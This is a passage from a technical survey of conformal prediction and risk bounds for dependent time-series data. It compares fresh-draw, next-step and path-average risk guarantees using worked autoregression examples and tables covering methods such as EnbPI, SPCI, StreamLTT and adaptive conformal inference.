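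Engineers often have one long record of a machine that started from a known state, so the record is not stationary at first. *Single Trajectory Conformal Prediction* (Lee and Matni, 2024) extends risk-controlling prediction sets to such records, for losses between 0 and 1. It replaces stationarity with the weaker assumption that the distribution of the observation τ steps ahead, given the past, approaches a fixed stationary distribution as τ grows. Let β*(τ) be the average total-variation distance between these two distributions, at the starting time that makes it largest.

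A stable linear system with normal noise has this property wherever it starts. At each step, the system multiplies its state by a fixed matrix and adds fresh noise. β*(τ) is at most a constant times ρ^τ, where ρ < 1 is the largest absolute value of the matrix's eigenvalues.

The method picks the smallest set size at which the average loss along the trajectory is below α, with no safety margin. Lee and Matni then bound the excess. They split the T observations into a interleaved subsamples, each with m observations that lie a steps apart. If the overall average is far from its expected value, at least one subsample average must be too. Each subsample behaves like m independent draws from the stationary distribution, up to an error in probability of mβ*(a). With probability at least 1−δ, the fresh-draw risk is therefore at most α + γ, where

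γ = √( ln(a / (δ − Tβ*(a))) / m ).

If the target is the distribution at a particular future time, τ steps after the data end, the bound increases by β*(τ).

The preprint's proof has a gap because it applies Hoeffding's inequality at a set size chosen using the same data. In the published version, Lee and Matni apply it at the smallest size whose true risk is at most α, a size that does not depend on the data. Checking this one size is enough, by the same argument Hultberg and colleagues use for independent data.

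For a year of data from the example chain, γ is at least 20.7 points, so the theorem cannot guarantee a risk of 10% at any set size. Even with five years, γ is barely below 10 points. Much of γ comes from requiring all the subsamples to behave well at once, when each has only about a fiftieth of the data. Lee and Matni report no experiments, but they suspect that a better analysis could remove this loss.

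They also try a more general form of decoupling, which compares each observation with a copy that has the same distribution given the past. It applies to any series in which the present does not depend on the future, and it gives bounds on the next-step risk. For the fresh-draw risk of a mixing series, it gives a margin of order 1/√T plus the largest distance that can remain after one step. In the example, this distance is 72 points after a bad hour, and more data do not reduce it.

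The table compares the levels at which the operator must calibrate to get 90% coverage of fresh draws with 95% confidence. All rows except the first allow for the dependence in the example chain.

| Method | Level with 999 hours | Level with 8,760 hours |
|---|---|---|
| Binomial, wrongly assuming independence | 91.6% | 90.5% |
| Normal approximation with the long-run variance | 94.7% | 91.6% |
| Thinning, then binomial | largest of 33 scores | 93.6% |
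| Hoeffding's inequality for Markov chains | no finite interval | 93.9% |
| Blocking with Bernstein's inequality, Oliveira and colleagues | no finite interval | 97.0% |
| Interleaved subsamples, Lee and Matni | no finite interval | no finite interval |

Thinning is the best of the finite-sample methods here, although it discards 39 of every 40 scores. The binomial calculation is exact, and the constants in the inequalities loosen the bound more than discarding scores does. But thinning still requires a bound on β, which the operator can rarely prove. The normal approximation requires only an estimate of the long-run variance and gives the narrowest interval, but it offers no guarantee at any particular sample size.

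### Sets chosen without a held-out sample

All these methods assume that the model comes from other data, so that q is a fixed number. If the operator uses the same data to choose the shape of the set and to count misses, the quantile depends on those data, and the set may have few misses only because she selected it for having few. She then needs a bound that holds for every rule she might have chosen.

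Lee and Matni note that such uniform bounds are often too conservative because they grow with the complexity of the model class. Calibration avoids this problem because it requires accuracy for only one model.

If the example's mixing coefficients apply to the full data, not only to the scores, the operator can certify rules using the 219 observations that lie 40 hours apart. She can certify a risk of at most 10% for a rule fixed in advance if it misses no more than 14 of the 219 answers. If she picks the best of 100 rules on these observations, the bound for each rule may fail with only a hundredth of the total allowed probability, so the limit drops to eight misses.

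The size of an infinite class is usually measured by its Vapnik–Chervonenkis (VC) dimension, the largest number of points that the class can divide in every possible way. Oliveira and colleagues use it to guarantee coverage in many groups of inputs at once, with a separate threshold for each. For example, there might be one group for each possible temperature, containing all hours warmer than that. This family of groups has a VC dimension of 1. If each group must contain at least 20% of the hours, the bound needs more than 850,000 pairs of blocks to bring its margin below 10 percentage points, so the result is of theoretical interest only.

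PAC-Bayes bounds depend on how far the data have moved the operator from her starting point. PAC stands for "probably approximately correct". Before seeing the data she assigns a weight to every rule, which gives a prior distribution π. Afterwards she may choose any other distribution Q over the rules. For m independent observations, with probability at least 1−δ and for all Q at once,

kl(r̂, r) ≤ [KL(Q, π) + ln(2√m/δ)] / m.

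Here r̂ and r are the observed and true miss rates, averaged over rules drawn from Q. KL is the relative entropy, which measures how far Q is from π, and kl is the relative entropy between two coins that land heads with probabilities r̂ and r. For dependent data, she can apply the bound to observations spaced a hours apart, adding (m−1)β(a) to the failure probability.

If π gives equal weight to 100 rules and Q selects one, KL is ln 100, or 4.6. With the same 219 observations, she can then certify a risk of 10% only if the rule has at most four misses. The direct calculation for 100 rules allows eight, so PAC-Bayes is the worse choice for a short list. However, it also works for infinite families, such as all possible settings of a neural network's weights, provided that Q remains close to π. The guarantee then holds for the average risk of rules drawn from Q, and a single rule may do worse.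 The prior also must not depend on the data, so she cannot base it on the hours just before the calibration period without accounting for the dependence between the two.

Scenario optimisation takes a different approach. It treats each observation as a constraint and looks for the smallest set that satisfies all of them, such as the smallest ellipse that contains every past error. For n independent observations and a convex problem with d adjustable parameters, the risk exceeds ε with probability at most

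P(Binomial(n, ε) ≤ d−1).

The proof uses the fact that at most d observations determine the solution. Given those observations, each of the others independently satisfies the constraint with probability equal to the true coverage. The probability that all of them do is therefore a power of that coverage, and summing over the possible choices of the determining observations gives the binomial tail.

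With dependent data this step fails, because a run of satisfied constraints may come from a single stretch of low scores. For example, a ceiling on the score has one parameter and can be set at the largest of 29 scores. The binomial formula gives a probability of 0.9²⁹, or 4.7%, that the ceiling's risk exceeds 10%. In the example chain, the probability is 0.9 × 0.98²⁸, or 51%.

The operator can repair the bound by solving the problem with only the observations that lie far apart and adding the mixing term to the failure probability. For a ceiling, she can then put the remaining observations back, because they can only raise it. She cannot do this for an ellipse, because the smallest ellipse around all the data need not contain the smallest ellipse around the spaced observations. A guarantee for the smaller sample therefore need not hold for the ellipse fitted to all the data.

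## Bounding the risk of the next prediction given the observed history

The operator bounds the fresh-draw risk by counting misses over many hours and treating those hours as repeated trials, but she may have no such trials for the next-step risk. If her last error was 2.013 standard deviations, she needs the distribution of the next error given that value. When errors vary continuously, that exact value has almost surely never occurred before, and neither has the longer history leading up to it.

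A series with only a few states avoids this problem. In the two-regime example, a year contains about 4,380 hours that follow a high-error hour, and she can calibrate on those alone if she can observe the regime. *Limits to consistent on-line forecasting for ergodic time series* (Györfi, Morvai and Yakowitz, 1998) shows that this approach works for any stationary ergodic series with finitely many values, if the forecast conditions on a fixed number of recent values. The forecast averages the values that followed earlier occurrences of the same string. With continuous values, she has to use hours with similar histories and assume that similar histories have similar futures.

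*The cost of enforcing long-run coverage* (2026) notes that when the data are independent, the coverage of a split conformal set, given the observed past, deviates from its target by an average of order 1/√t after t observations. With 999 scores, the average deviation is about 0.8 percentage points. In the autoregression with a coefficient of 0.9, the next-step risk of the interval from −1.645 to 1.645 deviates from 10% by an average of 13 percentage points, and more data do not reduce this deviation.

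### Impossibility results

The earlier proof showed that no useful prediction set can guarantee coverage at every value of a continuous input for every distribution. *The limits of distribution-free conditional predictive inference* (2019) states this result for independent data. It also applies to time series with an outside input such as temperature, because independent pairs are a special case of a stationary series. One proof in *Conformal Prediction Intervals with Temporal Dependence* (2022) uses a similar lemma by Lei and Wasserman.

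The result does not apply directly when the input is the past of the series, so dependent data need a separate proof. If the observations are independent, the past does not influence the next one, and split conformal prediction is enough to bound the next-step risk.

If a guarantee must hold after every history, it must hold after any history of distinct demand values. For any such history, we can construct a stationary Markov chain that could have produced it, but in which demand jumps to exactly 9,000 megawatts with probability 95% whenever it comes within a tiny distance of the latest value. No earlier value was that close, so the history gives no evidence against this chain. A set with a next-step risk of at most 10% under every such chain must therefore contain 9,000 and, by the same argument, every other value.

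Györfi and colleagues prove a limit on forecasting that holds even with unlimited data. In their example, a hidden counter goes from 0 to 1 to 2, and from then on either rises by one or returns to 0, with equal probability. The forecaster sees only a label, 0 or 1, attached to each value of the counter. When the counter reaches a new even value, the next label is 0 if the counter returns to 0, but if it rises, the next label belongs to an odd value that has never occurred. The true mean of the next label is therefore 0 or 1/2, depending on that unseen label. For any forecasting method, the labels can be chosen so that, with probability at least 1/8, the method's estimate of the next label's mean is wrong by 1/4 or more infinitely often.

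However, such moments become rare. The counter reaches 2k only once every 4^k steps on average, so a year of hourly data contains about six. A forecaster can therefore be nearly right with probability approaching one, and Györfi and colleagues describe methods that achieve this for every stationary ergodic series. *Weakly Convergent Nonparametric Forecasting of Stationary Time Series* (2008) uses estimates of the whole conditional distribution that converge in a similar sense. But the operator cannot tell from convergence alone how close she is after 999 hours.

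### Markov's inequality

A conditional guarantee only has to hold for all but a fraction δ of training sequences, and the operator can get one from a marginal guarantee. By the tower property, the next-step risk averages to the marginal risk ε over training sequences. A number that is never negative and has mean ε can reach a level a on at most a fraction ε/a of sequences, so

P(next-step risk ≥ a) ≤ ε/a.

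If the marginal risk is 1%, the risk of the next prediction given the observed history is at least 10% for at most a tenth of training sequences. This bound does not require the data to be stationary or mixing.

Bounding the next-step risk this way requires a wider set. In the autoregression, the fixed interval with a marginal risk of 1% runs from −2.576 to 2.576, which is 57% wider than the 90% interval. Its next-step risk reaches 10% when the latest error is larger than 2.24 in either direction. This happens in 2.5% of hours, so the inequality is conservative here.

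Small losses of coverage matter much more when the nominal risk is only 1%. With 999 hours and β(τ) = 2^−τ, Barber and Pananjady's theorem allows split conformal prediction to lose up to 1.2 points of average coverage. The average risk may then be as high as 2.2%, and the next-step risk could reach 10% on as many as 22% of training sequences.

Without further assumptions, no general bound can be tighter than Markov's inequality, even if the series mixes almost immediately. Suppose that scores are uniform between 0 and 1 and that the operator's method, given independent data, sets a ceiling of 0.99. Suppose also that the range is divided into a huge number of narrow cells, a tenth of which are marked at random. The next score exceeds 0.99 with probability 10% after a score in a marked cell, and never after any other score. It is uniformly distributed on whichever side of 0.99 it falls.

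The marginal risk is 0.1 × 10% = 1%. If there are enough cells, the series almost never visits the same one twice, so the data look like independent draws and the method still sets its ceiling at 0.99. The mixing coefficients are also small: β(1) is only 0.018, and β(2) is practically zero. But the next-step risk is 10% after a tenth of all histories and zero after the rest, which is the worst case Markov's inequality allows. To do better, the operator has to assume that neighbouring cells behave alike.

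### Leaving a time gap

If she needs a forecast for tomorrow rather than for the coming hour, she can use the fact that the influence of the present fades. Let the s-step risk be the probability that her set misses the answer s steps after the end of the training sequence D, given D. It differs from the fresh-draw risk by at most the total-variation distance between two distributions of the new observation: its distribution given D and its stationary distribution. Zimin and Lampert define β(s) as the expected value of a distance of this kind, so the average over training sequences is at most β(s). By Markov's inequality,

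|s-step risk − fresh-draw risk| ≤ β(s)/δ,

except with probability δ.

For the chain of bad and ordinary hours, β(s) = 0.18 × 0.8^s, so the bound at 24 hours and δ = 5% is 1.7 percentage points. If the operator has already shown with 95% confidence that her set has a fresh-draw risk of at most 10%, then its risk a day ahead is at most 11.7% with 90% confidence, because each of the two statements has up to a 5% chance of failing.

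In the autoregression, given an error of x, the error s hours later is normal with mean 0.9^s x and variance 1 − 0.81^s. The fixed 90% interval then has the following risks.

| Hours ahead | Risk after an error of 0 | Risk after an error of 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.02% | 64% |
| 5 | 4.2% | 28% |
| 10 | 7.9% | 16% |
| 20 | 9.7% | 11% |
| 24 | 9.9% | 10.3% |

The general bound is far looser. For large s, β(s) is about 0.9^s/π in this series, so at 24 hours and δ = 5% the bound is 51 percentage points. It takes 62 hours to fall to one point. The bound is this loose because total variation covers every possible set, including those most sensitive to a small shift in the mean. Such a shift changes the risk of a symmetric interval very little, since the risk added on one side nearly cancels the risk removed on the other.

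Leaving a gap between the data and the target does not help when the goal is to predict the coming hour. Zimin and Lampert point out that several earlier results on conditional risk either let this gap grow or averaged over a growing number of future steps. In both cases, the risk being bounded approaches the fresh-draw risk.

### A score that removes the dependence

The operator can do better for the coming hour if she knows how each error depends on the last. She can then score each new error by its distance from 0.9 times the previous one. In the autoregression, these scores are the absolute values of fresh noise, so they are independent of one another and of the past. The next-step and fresh-draw risks are therefore equal, and the binomial correction for independent data applies. With 999 scores, using the 915th smallest as the threshold gives a next-step risk of at most 10%, with 95%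 confidence. If she also knows the noise distribution, she can use the exact interval from the earlier example, which is 1.43 wide, compared with 3.29 for the fixed interval.

A somewhat wrong coefficient does limited damage. If she uses 0.8 and sets the width for an average risk of 10%, the interval has a width of 1.47, and its risk is 9% after an error of 0 and 13% after an error of 2. With a coefficient of 0.5, the width is 1.95 and the two risks are 3% and 35%. Even 35% is much lower than 64%, but in both cases the average of 10% doesn't show that the risk is higher after a large error.

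Bounding the risk of the next prediction given the observed history usually requires estimating the whole conditional distribution of the next answer. If the estimated cumulative distribution function is wrong by at most η at every point, an interval that contains 90% of the estimated distribution contains between 90% − 2η and 90% + 2η of the true one. The methods below differ in how they estimate this distribution or the risk itself, and in what happens if the estimate never converges to the truth.

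### Weighting hours with similar histories

Zimin and Lampert estimate the next-step risk of a rule with a weighted average of its past losses. The weight of each loss depends on how closely the d observations before it resemble the latest d observations. A smoothing kernel, such as a normal density, turns the distance between the two histories into a weight, and the bandwidth b sets how quickly the weight falls with distance.

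Suppose the operator has 999 hours of data from the autoregression and wants to estimate the risk of her fixed interval after an error of 2. About 22 earlier hours follow an error between 1.8 and 2.2. An estimate from 22 hours has a standard error of about 10 percentage points, and the true risk rises from 48% to 78% across this range. A narrower range would reduce the variation in risk but increase the standard error, because it would contain fewer hours. Around an error of 3, a range of the same width contains only about two hours.

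Zimin and Lampert prove that the estimate converges to the true risk, uniformly over a suitable class of rules, if the bandwidth shrinks slowly enough. The series must be stationary, β-mixing and bounded. Every possible history must have a probability density above some positive minimum, so that the series keeps returning close to it, and the risk must change smoothly with the history. A normal autoregression satisfies the density condition only if one cuts off its tails, where the operator most needs help.

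Some condition beyond ergodicity is necessary. Györfi and colleagues construct an ergodic series for which, with probability at least one half, a similar local average has an error of at least 0.5 at infinitely many sample sizes. At those sample sizes, the cell around the latest value contains no earlier observation.

Zimin and Lampert also give a finite-sample bound, which requires the densities to be twice differentiable. Its constants are so large that, with a normal kernel, a bandwidth of 0.1, a history of one value and a permitted error of 10 percentage points, the bound exceeds 100% with fewer than 400 million pairs of blocks. Each additional value in the history multiplies this number by at least 15.

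If d is too small, the estimator converges to the wrong target, the risk averaged over everything the short history leaves out. *State-Matched Sequence Conformal Prediction* (2026) includes this error in its bound. The method summarizes the past as a state, finds the k earlier states most similar to the present one, and takes a quantile of the scores that followed them. The bound on this quantile's error adds up the effects of predictive information missing from the state, the distance to the matches, and having only k matches. More data can reduce the last two but not the first. In the autoregression, if the state records temperature but not the last forecast error, the next-step risk after an error of 2 stays near 64% however long the series is.

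*Conformal Prediction for Multi-Step Forecasting* (He and Yang, 2026) applies kernel weights directly to the forecast errors. Its method, TRACK, gives past errors more weight when their covariates were similar to the current ones, and uses the weighted quantiles as the ends of the interval. For a joint set over several hours, TRACK divides the squared error at each horizon by its recent average, then averages the results over horizons. The division keeps the more uncertain later hours from dominating. In simulations and on hourly data from a wind farm and a bicycle-sharing system, TRACK's coverage within regions of the covariates was closer to the target than that of competing methods, with intervals of similar width.

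He and Yang's conditional guarantee concerns coverage given the current covariates, not the full history. Information about recent errors therefore helps only if the covariates include it. With many covariates, too few hours have similar values, and in their real-data studies He and Yang computed the weights from a few selected covariates.

### Discrepancy bounds

Kuznetsov and Mohri bound the next-step risk without assuming stationarity or mixing. In *Theory and Algorithms for Forecasting Time Series*, they give each past observation t a weight q_t and define the discrepancy as the next-step risk minus the weighted average of the risks that the rule had at earlier steps, given what had happened by then. For a class of rules, one takes the largest such difference. For a single rule fixed in advance and weights that sum to 1, their theorem implies that, with probability at least 1−δ,

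next-step risk ≤ weighted miss rate + discrepancy + √(2 ln(1/δ) Σq_t²).

The proof compares each loss with its expected value given the past. Each difference has mean zero under any form of dependence, so the weighted sum of the differences concentrates around zero.

With equal weights, a year of data and δ = 5%, the last term is 2.6 percentage points. For the fixed interval after an error of 2, the discrepancy is about 54 points, because the current risk is 64% and the average past risk was 10%. If the operator uses only hours that follow an error between 1.8 and 2.2, the discrepancy falls to about 2 points. But this leaves only about 193 hours, so the last term rises to 18 points. The bound would then be about 82% for a true risk of 64%.

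The theorem requires weights fixed in advance, so it does not strictly allow this second choice, in which the weights depend on the latest error. Zimin and Lampert note this limitation and add that Kuznetsov and Mohri's procedure for choosing weights is a heuristic with no guarantee of convergence.

The discrepancy depends on the rule as well as the series. An interval centred on 0.9 times the last error has the same risk at every step, so its discrepancy is zero with equal weights. If the operator knows the coefficient and her interval missed 10% of the hours in a year, its risk at the next step is at most 12.6%, with 95% confidence. If she instead centres the interval on 0.8 times the last error, the discrepancy after an error of 2 is about 2.5 percentage points.

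The inequality still holds when the forecasting model is poor, but the operator may not know the discrepancy, which includes the next-step risk she wants to bound. Kuznetsov and Mohri can estimate the discrepancy from data only under additional assumptions.

### When next-step learning is possible

Zimin and Lampert's *Learning Theory for Conditional Risk Minimization* gives learnability criteria that use discrepancies between pairs of time steps. For a given class of rules, the discrepancy between steps i and j is the largest difference between any one rule's next-step risks at those two steps. A class of series is learnable if some algorithm's next-step risk approaches that of the best of these rules, with probability tending to one.

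The 2017 procedure has to store every observation. *MACRO* (Zimin and Lampert, 2018) replaces that procedure with a list of learners, each used for one kind of situation. The algorithm needs an upper bound, computable from the data, on each pairwise discrepancy. For independent data the bound is 0, and for a Markov chain with discrete states it is 0 when the two states agree and 1 otherwise. At each step, the algorithm chooses the learner whose situation is closest to the present one, or starts a new learner if none is within a tolerance of ε. The new observation then updates every learner within that tolerance.

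If each learner picks the rule with the lowest average loss on its own data, the probability that the chosen rule's next-step risk exceeds the lowest possible by more than γ + 2ε falls exponentially with the number of updates per learner. The bound on this probability also includes a term for sequences that need too many learners or update some of them too rarely.

In a continuous state space, each learner accumulates updates slowly. For the autoregression with ε = 5%, a learner applies when the latest error is within about 0.06 of its starting point, so the range from −3 to 3 can require up to 100 learners. With 100 candidate rules, γ = 10% and δ = 5%, the theorem requires about 3,500 updates for each learner. Errors fall within 0.06 of 2 in 0.66% of hours, so a learner starting at 2 would need about 60 years of data to come within 20 points of the best rule.

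This theorem is a learnability result, which compares the learner only with the best rule in its class and so does not guarantee coverage. If every rule in the class is poor, the learner can meet the theorem's guarantee and still have a high risk. The loss also has to penalise width, because a rule that always outputs the whole real line never misses.

### EnbPI and its successors

*Conformal prediction for time series* (Xu and Xie, 2020) introduced ensemble batch prediction intervals (EnbPI), a method that does not set data aside for calibration. The method fits perhaps 50 models to resampled versions of the training data. For each past time step, it averages the forecasts of the models that did not train on that step and records the error. To get the endpoints of the next interval, it adds two quantiles of the most recent errors to the new forecast, choosing the quantiles that make the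 interval as short as possible. As new outcomes arrive, it replaces the oldest errors with new ones without refitting the models.

Xu and Xie assume that each answer equals an unknown function of the features plus an error. Let δ_T be a bound on how far the fitted function is from the true one, both at the new input and in root mean square over the T training points. If the errors are independent with a common distribution function whose slope is at most L, coverage given the new features differs from its target by at most

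12 √(ln(16T)/T) + 4(L+1)(δ_T^(2/3) + δ_T).

Even with a perfect model, the bound is 44 percentage points after a year of hourly data and falls to 10 points only after about 25 years. For strongly mixing errors, its first term shrinks more slowly, roughly like T^(−1/3).

If the model is inconsistent, neither δ_T nor the bound goes to zero. Xu and Xie give overfitting as one cause. Their bound on average coverage also contains δ_T, but Barber and Pananjady's theorem for split conformal prediction does not require the model to be accurate.

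When the errors are dependent, the next-step risk can be large even if the model is perfect. One of Xu and Xie's simulations uses autoregressive errors with a coefficient of 0.6 and a 95% target. If the model recovers the true function exactly, an interval based on the overall distribution of errors has a next-step risk of 17%, not 5%, after an error two standard deviations above zero. To check conditional coverage, Xu and Xie kept the forecast for one hour fixed, drew 100 new errors, and found coverage close to the target. This tests coverage given the features, which can be correct even if coverage given the last error is not.

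Meyer and Xu (2026), in *A Kernel Nonconformity Score for Multivariate Conformal Prediction*, bound coverage given the input, assuming that the new error is independent of the input. For mixing series, they prove only marginal coverage.

Xu and Xie (2022), in *Sequential Predictive Conformal Inference for Time Series*, identify dependent errors as a weakness of EnbPI. When they predicted solar radiation in Atlanta with a random forest, the errors were strongly correlated. Their newer method, SPCI, therefore uses another random forest to predict the quantiles of the next error from recent errors. In the autoregression, a perfect quantile estimate would give the interval of width 1.43. On real data, SPCI gave much narrower intervals than other conformal methods without losing coverage.

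SPCI's conditional guarantee is asymptotic, and it depends on consistent quantile estimates, as *Conformal Prediction Algorithms for Time Series Forecasting* (2026) also notes. Random forests cannot extrapolate, so their estimates can be poor after rare histories. Suppose the latest error in the autoregression is 3.5, and the forest groups it with the 22 largest errors among 999 earlier hours. Those errors average about 2.4, so the predicted interval is too low and misses the next error with a probability of roughly 60%. An error this large occurs in only about four hours a year, so the resulting misses would barely affect overall coverage.

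### Distributional conformal prediction for Markov processes

Dai and colleagues estimate the distribution of the next value given the last p values and use it to define a conformal score. If F is the true conditional distribution function, then F evaluated at the observed next value is uniform between 0 and 1 and independent of the past. Applying F to each observation in turn therefore converts a Markov series into independent uniform numbers.

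F is unknown in practice, so Dai and colleagues replace it with a kernel estimate. To test a candidate for the next value, they add it to the data, re-estimate F and compute how far each transformed value lies from 1/2. They keep the candidate if its distance is not among the largest.

The series must be a stationary Markov process that mixes exponentially fast, with values in a bounded range and a smooth conditional distribution. For N observations and bandwidth h, the largest error in the estimate of F is then, with high probability, of order

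log N/√(N h^p) + h².

The best bandwidth gives an error of order N^(−2/(4+p)), up to logarithms. Halving the error takes about six times as much data when p = 1 and about 23 times as much when p = 5.

Dai and colleagues tested the method on two simulated series in which the next value depends only on the last one. For each setting, they generated 1,000 training sequences and drew 5,000 possible next values after each one to measure each set's next-step coverage directly. In one experiment, the next value was the sine of the last value, plus normal noise, and the target coverage was 90%. Average coverage was 89.2% with both 50 and 1,000 observations, but its standard deviation across sets fell from 6.6 percentage points to 2.6. If coverage is roughly normally distributed, about one set in twenty still had coverage below 85% with 1,000 observations.

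By comparison, the standard deviation with 1,000 independent scores would be about 0.95 points. Twenty times as much data reduced the spread by a factor of 2.5, while a 1/√n rate would have reduced it by a factor of 4.5. This is consistent with the slower rate for conditional distributions. The method also produced some extremely wide intervals. A variant that leaves out each observation when transforming it gave more consistent widths, but its coverage varied more, with a standard deviation of 3.5 points.

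With windows of 100 weeks, both versions covered about 87% of outcomes on ten years of weekly S&P 500 returns, against a nominal 90%. This measures only the overall frequency of misses. The risk of the next prediction given the past cannot be estimated directly from a single history, because only one outcome follows each past.

The guarantee fails if the series has a longer memory than the assumed p steps. With p = 1, the estimate converges to the distribution of the next value given only the last one. If the value before that also matters, the next-step risk differs from its target level after some histories, even with unlimited data.

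A forecaster can limit the consequences of a wrong model by estimating F on an early part of the series, freezing the estimate, and calibrating the resulting score on a later part. If the series mixes, Barber and Pananjady's bound on average coverage then applies however poor the estimate is. If she also sets the marginal risk at 1%, Markov's inequality limits how often the next-step risk can reach 10%, whether or not the model is right.

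In the autoregression, this does not have to make the interval wide. With the correct coefficient, a 99% interval has a width of 2.25, narrower than the fixed 90% interval, and a next-step risk of 1% after every history. With a coefficient of 0.5, the width is 3.05 and the risk after an error of 2 is about 5%.

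## Bounding the average risk along a running stream

For a system that keeps updating its model or threshold, the path-average risk is the one to bound. It is much easier to bound than any single next-step risk, and the bound requires no assumptions about stationarity, mixing or model quality.

### The martingale bound

Let L_t be the loss in hour t, which is 1 for a miss and 0 for a hit, and let r_t be the next-step risk, the expected value of L_t given everything known before the answer arrives. The differences L_t − r_t are called martingale differences because each has mean zero given any past. They behave like a gambler's winnings in a fair game, where the stakes may depend on earlier rounds but the expected winnings from the next round are always zero.

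Azuma's inequality extends Hoeffding's inequality to such sequences. For a rule fixed in advance and N losses between 0 and 1, with probability at least 1−δ,

path-average risk ≤ average loss + √(ln(1/δ)/(2N)).

With N = 1,000 and δ = 0.05, the margin is 0.039. If the operator's interval missed 60 of the 1,000 hours, the upper bound on its average next-step risk over all 1,000 hours is 6% + 3.9% = 9.9%.

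Xu and Lu give a short proof. Given the past, L_t − r_t lies in an interval of length 1, so by Hoeffding's lemma the conditional mean of exp(−s(L_t − r_t)) is at most exp(s²/8) for any s > 0. The product of these factors over the N hours therefore has a mean of at most exp(Ns²/8). By Markov's inequality, the probability that the average loss is at least γ below the path-average risk is at most exp(−sNγ + Ns²/8). Choosing s = 4γ gives the bound exp(−2Nγ²), the same as for independent data.

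Dependence affects the target, which is the path-average risk, and not the margin around it. For the autoregression with coefficient 0.9 and the fixed interval that misses 10% of hours in the long run, the miss rate over 1,000 hours has a standard deviation of about 2.5 percentage points, mainly because some stretches contain more large errors than others. The next-step risks are also higher in those stretches, so the path-average risk varies too, with a standard deviation of 1.9 points. The miss rate differs from it by only about 0.7 points.

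The set may also change from hour to hour, as long as each hour's set depends only on what was known before that hour's answer. The bound fails if the operator uses the answers to choose the rule. For example, if she sets a ceiling at the highest score in the past 1,000 hours, that ceiling has no misses in those hours, but its risk in them was not zero. To choose the best of 100 rules fixed beforehand, she has to replace ln(1/δ) with ln(100/δ), which raises the margin from 3.9 to 6.2 points.

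For infinite families, the margin must depend on some measure of complexity, such as the relative entropy in PAC-Bayes bounds. *PAC-Bayesian Meta-Learning for Few-Shot Identification of Linear Dynamical Systems* (Huang and Michailidis, 2026) combines such a bound with the martingale argument for models fitted to a single trajectory.

### Certifying several candidates with StreamLTT

StreamLTT, which Xu and Lu published in November 2026, uses the martingale bound to choose among several policies. It builds on Learn then Test, a framework for independent data that certifies a policy by rejecting the hypothesis that the policy is unsafe. For example, the operator might consider 20 interval widths around a frozen model's forecasts and tolerate a path-average risk of 10%.

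1. She fixes the 20 widths before the stream begins.
2. She runs all of them on the same N hours and counts the misses of each.
3. For each width, she tests the hypothesis that its path-average risk is above 10%. The p-value is exp(−2N(0.1 − miss rate)²) if the miss rate is below 10%, and 1 otherwise.
4. She corrects for the number of tests. The simplest way is Bonferroni's, which certifies a width only if its p-value is at most δ/20.
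5. She picks any certified width, such as the narrowest.

With probability at least 1−δ, every certified width has a path-average risk of at most 10%, so the choice in the last step needs no further correction. With 1,000 hours and δ = 5%, a width is certified if it has at most 45 misses.

Xu and Lu also offer a less conservative test based on a normal approximation. It replaces the worst-case variance with an estimate, the sum of r̂_t(1 − r̂_t) over the stream, where r̂_t is the estimated next-step risk. If this sum is 64, the standard deviation is eight misses, and a width qualifies with up to 77 misses. But the approximation holds only for long streams, and the estimated risks must approach the true ones on average. The operator can avoid estimating the risks by using 90, the largest possible sum when they average 10%, which lowers the limit to 73 misses.

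Xu and Lu ran experiments on seven public series of energy use, road traffic and temperature. They trained a neural network on the first 20% of each series to forecast one step ahead, froze it, and tested the candidate policies on the last 70%. They considered seven kinds of error, such as the true value falling outside the interval or a failure to predict a reversal of the trend. The limit was 10% for six of them and 5% for the other.

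With δ = 10%, the riskiest policy that the normal test certified was on average 0.9 percentage points below its limit. In 9.0% of repetitions, the test certified at least one policy whose risk was above the limit. The highest rate among the 49 combinations of series and error was 11.7%, which is unsurprising for the largest of 49 estimates. With the Hoeffding test, the average gap was 1.2 points and there were almost no false certifications. Competing methods, including two that allow for dependence, had gaps of about 3 points.

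Xu and Lu attribute StreamLTT's advantage mainly to the choice of risk, but this is hard to accept given the formulas. StreamLTT's Hoeffding test gives the same p-value as Hoeffding's test for independent data. One of the competing methods uses the Hoeffding–Bentkus test, which never gives a larger p-value on the same losses, so it should certify every policy that StreamLTT's Hoeffding test does. Yet for interval misses, the riskiest certified width had an average risk of 9.2% with StreamLTT and between 4.3% and 5.1% with the competing method. Xu and Lu also do not explain how they obtained true next-step risks and 2,000 independent repetitions from real series, in which each hour has only one outcome. These problems leave the size of the improvement in doubt, but they do not affect the theorems.

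The certificate covers only the N hours that the operator observed. If they were all in summer, it provides no bound for the winter. Even in a stationary series, she cannot apply the figure to future hours unadjusted. In the autoregression, the path-average risk over a typical stretch of 1,000 hours differs from the long-run risk by about 1.9 points, so a forecast of future risk again needs a margin that allows for dependence.

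### Adaptive conformal inference

Rather than test a fixed rule, the operator can adjust her set after every outcome so that its miss rate has to approach the target. Gibbs and Candès (2021), in *Adaptive Conformal Inference Under Distribution Shift*, introduced a simple way to do this. At hour t, the set contains every candidate whose score is at or below the 1−α_t quantile of past scores. The level α_t usually starts at α and then changes according to

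α_{t+1} = α_t + γ(α − e_t),

where e_t is 1 after a miss and 0 after a hit, and γ is the step size. With α = 0.1 and γ = 0.005, a miss lowers the level by 0.0045, which makes the next set larger. A hit raises it by 0.0005, so nine hits cancel one miss.

The long-run miss rate follows from arithmetic. When the level falls below 0, the method outputs the whole real line. The next outcome is then a hit, and the level rises again. Above 1, the method outputs the empty set, which misses, and the level falls. The level therefore always stays between −γ and 1+γ. Adding up the updates over T hours shows that the total change in the level is γ times the difference between the target number of misses, αT, and the actual number. Since the total change is limited,

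|miss rate − α| ≤ (max(α₁, 1−α₁) + γ) / (γT).

The long-run guarantee holds for every sequence of outcomes, even one that an adversary chooses after seeing the earlier sets. *Online conformal inference with retrospective adjustment for faster adaptation to distribution shift* (2025) changes how the sets are built but keeps the same update, so the guarantee carries over.

A larger step size tightens the bound but makes the sets less stable. The table uses a 90% target and a starting level of 0.1. The last column gives the spread of the next-step risk in the easiest case, where the data are independent and the operator knows the exact quantiles of the scores.

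| Step size γ | Largest gap from 90% over 1,000 hours | Largest gap over a year | Misses in a row until the interval is infinite | Standard deviation of the next-step risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.005 | 18.1 points | 2.1 points | 23 | 1.5 points |
| 0.02 | 4.6 points | 0.5 points | 6 | 3.0 points |
| 0.05 | 1.9 points | 0.2 points | 3 | about 4.7 points |

If the outcomes are random, the operator can combine this bound with Azuma's inequality. With γ = 0.005, her miss rate over a year (8,760 hours) is at most 12.1%, and the martingale margin is 1.3 percentage points. The next-step risks of her sets therefore average at most 13.4%, with 95% confidence.

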